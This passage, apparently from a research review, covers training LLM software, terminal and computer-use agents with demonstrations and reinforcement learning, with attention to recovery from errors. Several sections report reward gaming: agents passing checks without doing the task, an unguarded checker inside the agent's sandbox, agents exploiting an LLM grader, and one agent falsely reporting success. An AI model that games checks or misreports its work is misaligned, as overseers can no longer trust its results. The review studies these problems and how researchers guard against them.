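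Plain GRPO on a set of this size can also leave a model worse than it was before training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. Its reward rose at first, but within 30 steps its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

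With more practice and more help, reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to raise Qwen3-32B from 24.4 to 39.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, with 4,500 tasks and about 64,000 attempts. In the same evaluation, the 32B model from *SWE-smith*, which was trained to copy expert trajectories, scored 38 percent. The two agents started from different models, so we can't conclude that practice and copying work equally well, only that an agent can reach that level without an expert to copy.

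Cao, Li and colleagues helped the agent in two ways. They gave it a special tool for searching code, because agents with only a shell failed so often (50 of 64 attempts, for example) that there was little to learn from. The agent kept most of its improvement when they removed the tool for the test. They also added hints during training, which suggested what to try after a failed command or warned that turns were running out. Without the hints, agents tended to repeat similar actions and make no progress. The hints thus served one function of the teacher in DAgger, which is to get the agent out of a bad state before the whole attempt is lost.

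### Practice after demonstrations

After cloning, Song and colleagues trained their agents with a version of GRPO. The 4B agent improved from 27.6 to 33.4 percent, a gain of 5.8 points with an interval from about 0 to 12. The 32B agent improved from 57.8 to 61.4 percent, a gain of 3.6 points with an interval from about −2 to 10. Song and colleagues quote a score of 6.2 percent for the untrained 32B model in OpenHands. Based on that score, cloning produced more than 90 percent of the 32B agent's total improvement, an even larger share than in Li and colleagues' experiment.

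This second stage worked only after the researchers changed how they handled runs that ended without a submission. These runs had received no reward even when the code was already correct, so training discouraged correct code along with incorrect code, and performance eventually collapsed. The researchers fixed this by submitting whatever the agent had produced when it reached a limit, and giving half the normal reward if that submission passed the tests.

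Practice may help more with other parts of the job. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains agents to write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes once the code is correctly fixed. The cloned agent managed this for 39.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to about 62 percent when extra demonstrations were bringing diminishing improvements. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the success rate on bug fixes in several programming languages from about 32 to 42 percent, though the second figure is the highest point on the training curve.

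Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested whether a supervised start makes practice more productive. Their agent is Qwen3-Coder-30B, which Li and colleagues used as the teacher. They trained it on 230 SWE-bench Verified issues and tested it on the other 270. The supervised stage used the model's own runs rather than those of a stronger expert. They collected these runs with several search strategies and weighted them by quality.

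| Training | Success on 270 issues |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Supervised stage only | 35.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 35.9% |
| Both stages | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 4.0 points to the untrained model and 7.8 to the supervised one. With 270 test issues, the interval for the second gain runs from roughly 0 to 16 points, so the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. The pattern reversed on SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of 731 issues. There, reinforcement learning added 13.2 points to the untrained model, taking it from 2.3 to 15.5 percent, but only 4.5 to the supervised one. The untrained model scored so low on this set that either training stage alone brought it to about the same level.

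The choice of reward mattered too. The 43.0 percent came from rewarding the agent both for correct patches and for writing tests that catch incorrect ones. When Mohsin and colleagues rewarded only correct patches, with the same issues and number of attempts, the supervised agent reached 39.6 percent. Both agents learned from runs they had produced themselves, so the extra 3.4 points, if real, came from the reward and not from correcting covariate shift.

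## Terminal and long-context agents: what reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations

Agents rarely pass every test on longer jobs, so a pass-or-fail reward gives them little to learn from. Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent (2026) faced this problem in *T1* while training an agent of the same name to work in a Linux shell, sometimes for more than 300 turns. They started from a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token. They compared this model with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, then trained the fine-tuned version further with reinforcement learning.

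The main test is Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, such as building an old graphics program from its source code. The agent carries out each task by typing commands, and software then checks the state of the machine. The scaffold, Terminus-2, passes the commands to the shell and returns the output. Two other benchmarks contain harder or longer tasks, and one of them, Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, gives partial credit for unfinished work.

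| Benchmark | Tasks | Original model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 100 | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (average score out of 100) | 46 | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 72 percent of the total improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 54 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard and 48 percent on the long-horizon tasks. If reinforcement learning helped mainly by stopping errors from compounding, its share should be largest on the longest tasks. But 46 tasks are too few to settle this, and with partial credit, late mistakes lower the score less because the agent keeps the points it has already earned. T1 also had less practice on slow tasks, because at each training step the researchers started 560 attempts, trained on the first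 512 to finish, and cancelled the rest.

### Counting passed checks

The first reinforcement-learning run started from the original model and used a pass-or-fail reward on 14,601 tasks. After 30 steps, it had raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8 to 47.2 percent, a gain of three tasks, but it never reached the supervised model's 49.4 percent. Yang and colleagues blame the sparse reward, which gives an agent that meets nine of a task's ten requirements the same zero as one that does nothing.

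For later runs, they used tasks whose checking program reports each check separately. If $P$ is the number of checks that pass, the reward is

$$R = \frac{P}{20}$$

The reward depends on the number of checks passed, not the fraction, because the harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. But the median task has only four checks, so solving it completely earns 0.2, less than passing half the checks on a task with 20.

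The reward still arrives as a single number at the end of the run. To divide the credit among the turns, the researchers used PPO and let its baseline change during the run. PPO's second network, the critic, updates its forecast $V(s)$ of the final reward as the history grows, and each token gets the weight

$$A = R - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic forecasts a reward of 0.2 at the start and 0.45 once the agent has found a bug, but the agent then makes a bad edit and ends with a reward of 0.1. The search tokens get a weight of −0.1 and the edit tokens get −0.35, so training discourages the bad edit much more than the good search. GRPO would give all these tokens the same weight.

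With this reward, the supervised model improved to 56.2 percent after 10 steps and eventually to 64.0 percent. That doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because the successful run also differed from the pass-or-fail run in its tasks, starting model and critic. Its critic had already trained on the earlier tasks, while the critic in the pass-or-fail run started from scratch and added noise to the weights in 30 of 58 recorded steps.

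The successful training run also corrected a mismatch in how tokens were routed. The model sends each token through 8 of 256 sub-networks in every layer. The software that updates the model can choose different sub-networks from the software that generated the attempt, so an update may change parameters that had nothing to do with the action. The researchers recorded the original choices and reused them during the update. They acknowledge that isolating the effect of the reward would require a pass-or-fail training run that matched the successful one in these other respects.

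A short trial with GRPO suggests that rewarding agents for the number of checks they pass may not be enough. With the same reward, GRPO scored 51.7 percent after both 10 and 20 steps, four tasks behind PPO after 10 steps. Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, a problem that probably also held back Li and colleagues' bug-fixing agents. The argument is less convincing here because failed attempts can pass different numbers of checks and so earn different rewards.

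### Guarding against gaming

Reinforcement learning rewards any behavior that makes the checks pass, including tricks that leave the task undone. Rejection sampling relies on similar checks, but it filters a fixed set of runs. In reinforcement learning, a successful trick becomes more common in later runs and earns more reward, so the problem can grow.

Yang and colleagues' main defence was to remove tasks that an agent could game. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to check for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, and checks too weak to confirm that the agent had achieved the goal. It accepted 5,902 tasks, rated 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. They then repaired the instructions for 6,875 tasks and repeated the audit. The three counts add up to 15,000, the size of the final training set, so it's unclear how many tasks the audit removed.

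Rewarding each passed check can also encourage an agent to keep going just to pass more. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, runs grew longer without limit. The researchers watched for this in T1, but its training runs levelled off at about 21 turns on average, up from 10, so they added no length penalty. They also kept the divisor at 20 throughout. A divisor based on the highest count in each batch could have let one extreme run change the reward for all the others.

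The checking program runs inside the sandbox the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering during the run. Yang and colleagues propose read-only tests and checks on the test files as next steps. They don't report how often T1 gamed its training tasks. T1 also improved on separate benchmarks, so it probably didn't learn only tricks specific to its training tasks, though a general way of tampering with tests could work on the benchmarks too.

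### What 89 tasks can establish

The supervised agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is equivalent to 44 solved tasks and T1's to 57. If the results were independent, the 14.6-point gain from reinforcement learning would have a standard error of 7.3 points and a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 29. The 5.6-point gain from demonstrations would have an interval from about −9 to 20. Yang and colleagues attribute nearly three-quarters of the improvement to reinforcement learning, but the 9-point difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 13. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the agents attempted the same tasks, three times each, but the benchmark is still too small to measure each method's share of the improvement precisely.

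The researchers also tested T1 on this benchmark after every ten training steps and reported the highest score. From step 20 to step 60, the score stayed between 55.1 and 57.3 percent, and using those scores would put the gain at 6 to 8 points. The score then rose to 61.8 percent at step 70 and 64.0 percent at step 110. Some of that late rise may be real, since the score on the long-horizon benchmark also rose between steps 70 and 110, from 25.5 to 27.9.

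The agents may also have had different limits on their runs. Yang and colleagues state a maximum of 60 turns for every model, but T1 averaged 94.4 turns in one evaluation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 31.5 for the supervised agent. In their case studies, the supervised agent could take 100 turns, while T1 could take 500 and had more room for its history and output. Wei and colleagues found that allowing web agents more turns can raise success without further training, so part of T1's gain may come from how the researchers tested it.

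It's also unclear which model produced the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues describe the demonstration stage only as "rejection-sampling-style fine-tuning" and mention a pool of 37,484 synthetic tasks. If a stronger model produced the runs, the comparison is between copying an expert and learning from the model's own attempts. If the original Qwen model produced them, both stages trained on the model's own behaviour, and the comparison shows little about the limits of copying an expert.

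Extra tasks are a weaker explanation for the gain here than for WebAgent-R1, because T1's 15,000 training tasks came from the same synthesis process as the demonstration pool. A separate reinforcement-learning run on the demonstration pool itself also raised the supervised model to 59.9 percent. Extra training is harder to rule out. T1 trained on about 56,000 attempts over 110 steps of roughly an hour each. Yang and colleagues don't report how much compute the supervised stage used or test what the same compute would have achieved with more demonstrations.

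### What T1 did differently

Two case studies show how the agent's behaviour changed. In one, the agent had to download, build and install version 2.2 of POV-Ray, a graphics program, but the usual download site no longer had it. The supervised agent worked out that it was downloading a web page instead of the program and needed another source, but it kept trying the same site. Each failed download added a page of useless text to its history, which overflowed 51 times. Placeholder replies from the scaffold took up 50 of its 100 turns. T1 also worked out the problem, but it switched to another site and finished in 65 turns.

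This is a clear example of compounding error, because the supervised agent's response to one failure made the next turns harder. It could diagnose the problem but didn't act on the diagnosis. It lacked T1's ability to abandon a plan at the right time, but the task didn't require any technical knowledge that it obviously lacked.

In the other case, both agents wrote a file that worked as a program in both Python and C. The task called for a single file, but the supervised agent left a compiled test program beside it and failed. T1 deleted the extra file and passed. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught T1 to clean up, or at least made it more likely to do so. This differs from recovery because cleaning up would help even if no earlier step had gone wrong.

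T1's persistence was sometimes wasted, as it used between 164 and 473 turns on each of six tasks that it failed to solve. Its success rate rose with reinforcement learning from 58 to 78 percent on tasks rated medium, but only from 30 to 33 percent on hard ones.

### Were the demonstrations too short?

A cloned agent may also fail to change course because its demonstrations were cut off before the teacher changed course. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested how much this truncation matters by training Qwen3-8B to imitate 59,407 completed terminal runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, cut off at one of four lengths. About two-thirds of the runs continued beyond 8,192 tokens, so the two shorter limits removed the end of most demonstrations.

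Each agent attempted every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0, an earlier version of the benchmark, eight times. The table gives averages over four repetitions of that test.

| Training cut-off (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 8 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 9 | 35 hours |
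| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 9 | 51 hours |

Extending the cut-off from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens increased the number of successful attempts by 42 percent. Some individual results look like direct effects of truncation. For example, the two agents trained on the shortest demonstrations never solved a task that involved cracking an archive's password. The other two solved it in four and five of their eight attempts, and their runs on it averaged 27 and 33 turns.

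But longer demonstrations also gave the student more text to learn from. Dang and colleagues didn't compare them with an equal amount of text from the early parts of other runs, so the table can't show how much of the gain came specifically from the later steps.

Extending the cut-off again, to 16,384 tokens, brought no overall improvement. The agent did better on eleven tasks and worse on thirteen. It repaired an old Fortran build, which always fails on the first attempt, seven times out of eight, up from three. On other tasks, the agent trained on the longest demonstrations sometimes kept changing a script that already worked until it broke.

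Dang and colleagues explain the plateau with a bound on imitation error. Suppose the student trains on the first $H$ decisions in each of $N$ demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average error over the full task exceeds that of the best possible student by no more than

$$B(H) + k\sqrt{\frac{C(H)+\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $B(H)$ is the penalty for leaving out later decisions, and $k$ is a constant. Dang and colleagues assume that $B(H)$ never rises as the demonstrations get longer. $C(H)$, which measures the variety of behaviour the student must learn to tell apart, never falls as they get longer. An intermediate length may therefore give the lowest bound. But the bound is an upper limit on errors in states the teacher reached, so it doesn't prove that the student's success on its own runs must level off.

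The training schedule seems to have caused at least part of the plateau. When the researchers continued training the 8,192-token agent on all the long demonstrations, successes with the longest cut-off rose from 110 to 123. Using only the three-quarters of demonstrations whose later parts the agent predicted best gave 126, while using a random three-quarters gave 122. Most of the improvement therefore came from training in two stages, or from the extra passes through the data this involved, rather than from selecting demonstrations.

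These agents also recovered from errors more often than the simplest account of compounding error would predict. At every cut-off, between 74 and 78 percent of successful runs contained at least one command error. Many of these errors were probably minor, such as a reference to a missing file, but the agents had learned to carry on after them by imitation alone. Nobody had collected examples of recovery on purpose, but the teacher's runs could include them whenever the teacher made a mistake.

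The share of successful runs that contained errors didn't rise as the demonstrations got longer. So longer demonstrations don't seem to have improved recovery from errors more than they improved overall performance, though a proper comparison would also need to count errors in failed runs.

### Learning to take notes

Long tasks can also outgrow the model's context. An agent that loses part of its history may repeat work even if it made no mistake. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, 98.3 percent of attempts to summarise the full history failed because of a faulty setting. The scaffold kept only a short fragment of the history, so the agents repeated finished work and their average attempt at a task grew from 22 to 30 turns.

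In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to manage its own history. The agent searches books of up to 2.5 million tokens to answer questions about them, but never holds more than about 20,000 tokens in its context. It can write notes at any time. When its context fills up, the scaffold deletes the history up to the latest note but keeps the saved notes and the more recent turns.

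| Training | Accuracy on 4,708 questions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 42.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 57.5% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 66.3% |

Training with both stages scored 23.9 points higher than demonstrations alone and 8.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. If the questions were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 1 point. The questions come from only about 160 books, so the true standard error is larger, but chance is much less of a concern than with T1's 89 tasks.

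The demonstrations contained a strategy that the teacher, GLM-5.3, didn't use by itself. In 12,000 trial runs, it never wrote notes that met the researchers' rules, which require the agent to save its progress before each reset and avoid repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore took mostly correct runs by the teacher and had it add notes afterwards on what it had found, what mistakes to avoid and what to do next. The student trained on about 6,000 of these edited runs. It then trained with GRPO on about 17,000 questions, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for valid notes.

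In Zhang and colleagues' account, demonstrations teach the agent when to write a note, what to put in it and how to resume work, and reinforcement learning makes this strategy reliable. An agent trained only on demonstrations resets its context too often and, they suggest, accumulates errors from one context to the next. Reinforcement learning lets it learn from its own runs which uses of the strategy work. Without demonstrations, however, the agent rarely produces a good example of note-taking for the reward to reinforce.

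The training curves support much of this account. The agent cloned from demonstrations and the one without them started reinforcement learning at nearly the same accuracy, but the cloned agent reset its context more than four times as often. The agent without demonstrations had almost stopped resetting after 20 steps. The cloned agent also cut back at first, then settled on occasional resets and ended with higher accuracy.

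The advantage also depended on being able to continue after the context filled up. A version trained with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which also learned to state its confidence, scored 66.9 percent when it could continue and 58.6 percent when limited to one context. The lower score is close to the 57.5 percent that reinforcement learning achieved without demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning alone worked much better here than in the early web studies, probably because Qwen3-8B could already answer about a third of the questions and so had plenty of successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each reinforcement-learning experiment took about 1,000 GPU-hours and each supervised one about 25, so the 23.9-point gain over demonstrations alone came with about 40 times as much training computation.

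Here too, agents in early experiments often gamed the reward by exploiting the language model that graded their answers. Zhang and colleagues responded by screening each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before awarding any reward. They also used a different model to grade the final test, so that exploiting weaknesses specific to the training grader wouldn't raise an agent's score. Even with screening, gaming distorted one validation result, and they tightened the limit on answer length.

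Another test approximates the repair experiment that would reveal compounding error. When the agent reported low confidence in its answer, the scaffold sent it back to an earlier note to retry from there, and eventually to the beginning. This raised the cloned agent's accuracy from 46.6 to 59.1 percent, but added only about 1 point after reinforcement learning. The cloned agent could evidently answer many questions that it first got wrong, and some of its failures may have begun with a mistake after the earlier note. But going back also gave it more chances to succeed by luck. The agent trained with reinforcement learning had less opportunity to benefit, because by the end of training it reported low confidence in only 30 to 40 percent of its wrong answers.

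## Computer-use agents: recovering from their own mistakes

In MEMENTO, the scaffold made the agent retry whenever it reported low confidence. An agent without such a scaffold has to notice its mistake before it can recover, and a desktop may show little sign of one. A computer-use agent reads screenshots and operates programs with a mouse and keyboard, often with a shell as well. If it orders nine trophies when a document lists ten award categories, no error message appears and the next screen looks normal.

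Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, collected mistakes like this one from real runs and tested whether agents could recover from them.

### From 619 failures to 2,250 starting points

Hu and colleagues began with MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and shopping. A capable agent finishes most of these tasks in 20 to 45 steps. To make longer workflows, they fed the result of one task into the next, so the agent has to find a value that the second task's instruction originally gave. A typical workflow combines three tasks. They used 377 workflows to produce training data and kept 100 for testing. Each workflow exists as a program that runs by itself, so they know the correct value at every stage.

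They built the test as follows:

1. Six agents attempt the workflows: GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.5-35B, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B.
2. For each failed run, the researchers find the root cause, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have finished the task.
3. Experts repair any unrelated mistakes before that point, so the history contains exactly one.
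4. The researchers replay the run on a fresh copy of the computer and stop 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the mistake.
5. The same agent takes over. It gets the recorded history as its own, no warning, and up to 100 more steps.

The researchers took 2,250 states from the 619 failures, including 602 from immediately after the mistake and 231 from 25 steps later. The number falls because they skipped any point after the run had ended or the mistake had become obvious.

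Mistakes took a median of 17 steps to become obvious. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat the user's usual order from a restaurant. It failed to open the order history on step 3, carried on anyway, and falsely reported success on step 43.

Ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes of this sort. Hu and colleagues labelled a sample from AgentNet, a collection of human desktop recordings, and attributed about 84 percent of the errors to slips in execution, such as misclicks and typos, which became visible within one step. Among the six agents, such slips made up only 19 percent of root causes, while 57 percent were errors of planning or perception, such as opening the tax return for the wrong year. An agent trained to imitate human recordings might therefore learn to correct a misclick, but its training data would rarely show anyone discovering and repairing a bad decision made many steps earlier.

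### What agents do with an inherited mistake

The table shows the range of scores across the six takeover points. A task counts as solved, or a recovery counts as complete, if any of three runs succeeds.

| Agent | States | Source tasks solved from a clean start | Own errors noticed | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
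| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 571 | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Agents that are better at the tasks aren't reliably better at noticing their own mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved 13 times as many source tasks as OpenCUA-72B but noticed a smaller share of its own errors at every takeover point.

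Noticing an error didn't help much either. Averaged over the six agents, individual runs passed the final check 15.6 percent of the time when the agent had noticed the error and 12.2 percent when it hadn't. Agents often noticed an error but repaired only part of the damage or none of it.

Those single-run rates are higher than most of the best-of-three rates in the table, even though the best of three attempts should score higher than one. The grading may be the reason. A program checks the final result of the single runs, while a language model grades the best-of-three runs against a list of requirements and may be stricter. The appendix also once describes the best-of-three score as success in all three runs, which would explain the difference as well.

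These results understate how well agents normally recover from their mistakes. Every state comes from a failed run, so the agents are retrying mistakes they have already failed to fix once, and the mistakes they made and then repaired are missing. The language model that judged whether an agent had noticed the error also read only the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover, so noticing it later didn't count.

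The clean-start scores are for the short source tasks, and the workflows are much longer. If an agent solves 66.9 percent of source tasks and the parts of a workflow are independent, it would finish only about 30 percent of three-part workflows, even if no mistakes carried over from one part to the next.

Some of the states may also be unrecoverable. One agent had already ordered the nine trophies, and GPT 5.5 had emailed a colleague a work plan it had made up. In DAgger's bound, such mistakes correspond to a large $u$, the loss that remains even if an expert takes over immediately. People could finish a sample of the test runs to show how many were recoverable, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

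The highest figures also come from few cases. GPT 5.5 supplied only 69 states, so probably no more than about 13 were at 20 steps, where it scored 25.5 percent. No whole number of successes out of 13 or fewer gives that percentage, so either the count or the score must not mean what it appears to. Claude's 44.0 percent would fit 11 successes in 25 states.

If mistakes compound, recovery should get harder the longer an agent has been building on one. EvoCUA-32B's rate of complete recovery fell from 6.4 percent immediately after the mistake to 2.3 percent after 25 steps, while GPT 5.5's scores show no clear pattern. But the later takeover points include only mistakes that stayed hidden for a long time, and these may be harder to repair regardless of when the agent takes over. A fair test would compare the same failures at every takeover point.

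### Training on recoveries or on successes

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B to recover from mistakes. For each erroneous state from the training workflows, the model before fine-tuning tried to finish the task with a hint. The first hint identified the wrong step, the second added the evidence against it, and the third listed the affected data. The model had up to eight attempts with each hint. If all 24 failed, a teacher model made one attempt. The researchers kept the first continuation that passed the final check and removed the hint from the training example, so the model had to learn to notice the mistake unaided.

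This produced 8,577 recoveries. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. They tested both fine-tuned models on the states from Qwen's failures and on tasks from a clean start, including Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks on live websites.

| Training | Errors noticed | Average score after takeover (out of 100) | Complete recovery | Source tasks solved | Odysseys tasks solved |
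|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0 | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7 | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1 | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Recovery training made the agent notice many more errors and finish more of each task, but it almost never recovered completely. The practical benefit was larger on tasks the agent started itself. Its solve rate on the source tasks was 10.7 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained on successes, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 19 points if the results were independent. On Odysseys, its lead was 6.5 points, with an interval from about −3 to 16.

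The source tasks are an easy test in one respect, because the training workflows were assembled from them. Both students had that advantage, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it may have inflated their gains over the untrained model. Odysseys has different tasks and applications.

The compounding-error argument would predict a gain from a clean start, because an agent that can repair some of the mistakes it makes during these runs should finish more often. The base model, workflows and amount of text were the same in the comparison, so they can't explain the gain. The comparison also involved no reinforcement learning, so ordinary supervised training can produce this kind of gain if the examples start from states that follow a mistake.

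The two training sets may have differed in their actions as well as their states. Hu and colleagues list 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so the base model must have produced at least 5,227 (61 percent) of the 8,577 recoveries. The appendix describes the comparison data only as successful executions of the training workflows and doesn't name the agent that produced them. The base model solved only 9.2 percent of the short source tasks, so it is unlikely to have produced many successful runs of workflows about three times as long. If stronger agents produced them, the student trained on recoveries learned mostly from its own base model's actions, while the other student learned from other models' actions, which may be harder to learn.

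To separate the two, the researchers could have had the base model attempt the workflows from the beginning with similar hints, then trained a student on the successful attempts. That student would also learn from actions its own base model took with hints, but those attempts would not start from an inherited mistake.

Two smaller differences remain. The recoveries start partway through a task, so they give proportionately more practice at finishing it, as the expert takeovers in bug fixing did. It's also unclear how the researchers matched the token counts. The student given recoveries trains only on the recovery itself, not on the faulty history before it, so the two students may have trained on different amounts of text even if the total lengths were equal.

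The mistakes came from several agents, not only the student, so this isn't quite DAgger. The student's recovery skills carried over to other agents' mistakes. When it took over Kimi-K3's failures immediately after the mistake, it recovered completely in 16.6 percent of cases, compared with 11.6 percent for Kimi-K3. By 15 steps after the mistake, the advantage had gone. Kimi-K3 is far better at the source tasks, but the comparison favors any other agent because the researchers chose states from which Kimi-K3 had failed. They don't report how the untrained Qwen model did on the same states, which would show how much of the advantage came from training.

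The same student recovered completely in only 4.7 percent of the states that Qwen had left behind. A stronger agent has usually completed more of the task before its mistake, which leaves less to do. Low recovery rates from the weaker agents' states may therefore be partly due to the amount of unfinished work.

### Putting things back

One way to recover is to undo the damage and continue from the last good state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They used successful runs whose recorded actions succeeded again in three replays. Partway through each run, they told the same agent to go off course for a step or two, then gave it up to ten steps to return. They then replayed the rest of the original run, which should still have completed the task if the agent had restored everything that mattered. The screen also had to look almost the same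 as it had before the detour.

When nobody mentioned the error, agents rarely restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1 percent of the time. Telling the agents to go back and showing them the state to return to raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 points, so they had at least some ability to recover that they weren't using on their own.

This test is much stricter than a test of whether an agent can recover. An agent that opens the wrong menu, closes it and then completes the next step has recovered, but replaying the original actions from there might fail. In the six-turn bug fix, an agent that made a wrong edit could replace it with the right one without first restoring the original file.

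The instruction helped general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than it helped EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were trained specifically for computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to backtrack. That would be an important drawback of cloning, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after training. In Hu and colleagues' test, EvoCUA-32B noticed more of its own mistakes than Kimi-K3 did at every takeover point, so specialised training hadn't obviously made it worse at spotting errors.

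Bang and colleagues ran a separate experiment that comes close to the repair test for compounding error. They took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to locate the first mistake in each run. They then replayed each run to the step before the mistake and gave EvoCUA-32B up to five attempts to continue from there. It succeeded more often than when it restarted the task, especially in the first few attempts.

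So the work done before the mistake was worth keeping. But restarting also removes the mistake, so the comparison can't show how much harm the mistake did. To measure that, the researchers would also have needed to let the agent continue from the step after the mistake, with the same number of attempts.

Letting agents try to restore earlier states during whole tasks made little difference to their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 70.3 to 71.8 percent and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8 to 41.6, while UI-TARS fell from 17.3 to 15.7 and EvoCUA-32B from 54.9 to 51.6. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and most of the changes are about as large as the variation between runs. The two agents that got worse were also poor at restoring states, so their attempts may have done new damage.

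### Practising repairs

A terminal agent can practise recovery because its developer can save a failed attempt and restart from it many times. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt command-line tasks and saved the whole virtual machine whenever the model failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the failed state. They discarded repairs that failed, broke rules or were repetitive, leaving about 10,000, and fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 of these. As with the expert takeovers in bug fixing, only the stronger model's tokens counted towards the loss.

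Xie and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned student with a version of GRPO. At each update, the student made 16 attempts at each of eight ordinary tasks and 16 attempts to repair each of two saved failures. The saved failures were kept in a queue and used newest first, so most of the mistakes the student tried to repair came from a recent version of itself.

In a recovery group, all 16 attempts start from the same mistake, so the differences in reward that the agent learns from depend only on what it does next.

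| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| GRPO with recovery tasks | 34.8% |

The scores are consistent with a set of 89 tasks, in which case the last agent solved about six more than the one trained with standard GRPO. If the results were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference in their scores would run from about −7 to 20 points. The comparison also lacks an agent fine-tuned on ordinary successful runs, so the 5.6-point gain from the first stage could have come from copying a stronger model in any part of a task, not just in recovering from mistakes.

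One case illustrates what the practice may have taught. The task was to start a virtual machine that accepted connections on port 2222. The first launch stalled but kept the port occupied, so the next launch failed. Both agents took over from this point. The agent trained with standard GRPO kept changing processor and network settings and got the same error. The agent that had practised recovery looked up which process was using the port, found the stalled launch, stopped it and started the machine successfully.

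Xie and colleagues used a language model to judge how often agents corrected five types of error, and people then checked its judgments. The agent that practised recovery corrected the largest share of every type, but no more than 32 percent of any type except mistakes in using commands.

The training prompt stated that the agent's previous attempt had failed, so the agent practised finding and repairing a fault without first having to detect that something was wrong. Hu and colleagues' student had to do that as well. The agent gets no such warning in an ordinary benchmark run, so the gain suggests that some of this practice carries over. But part of the gain may have nothing to do with recovery, because the fully trained agent also improved from 73.3 to 93.3 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, which involve no terminal.

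### When the error is visible

Many errors are much easier to notice than a wrong number of trophies. A failed calculation, for example, usually returns an error message on the same turn. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind SWE-Gym) counted how often office-work agents corrected such errors. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 runs by Claude Opus 4.5, then used GRPO on about 1,000 further tasks, with a language model scoring the finished reports and spreadsheets. They tested on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks.

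| On GDPval | Untrained | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors fixed | 60.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Errors left unfixed when writing the document | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Tool-call steps per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool-call errors per task | 2.88 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| Average score (out of 100) | 32.4 | 45.3 | 51.0 |

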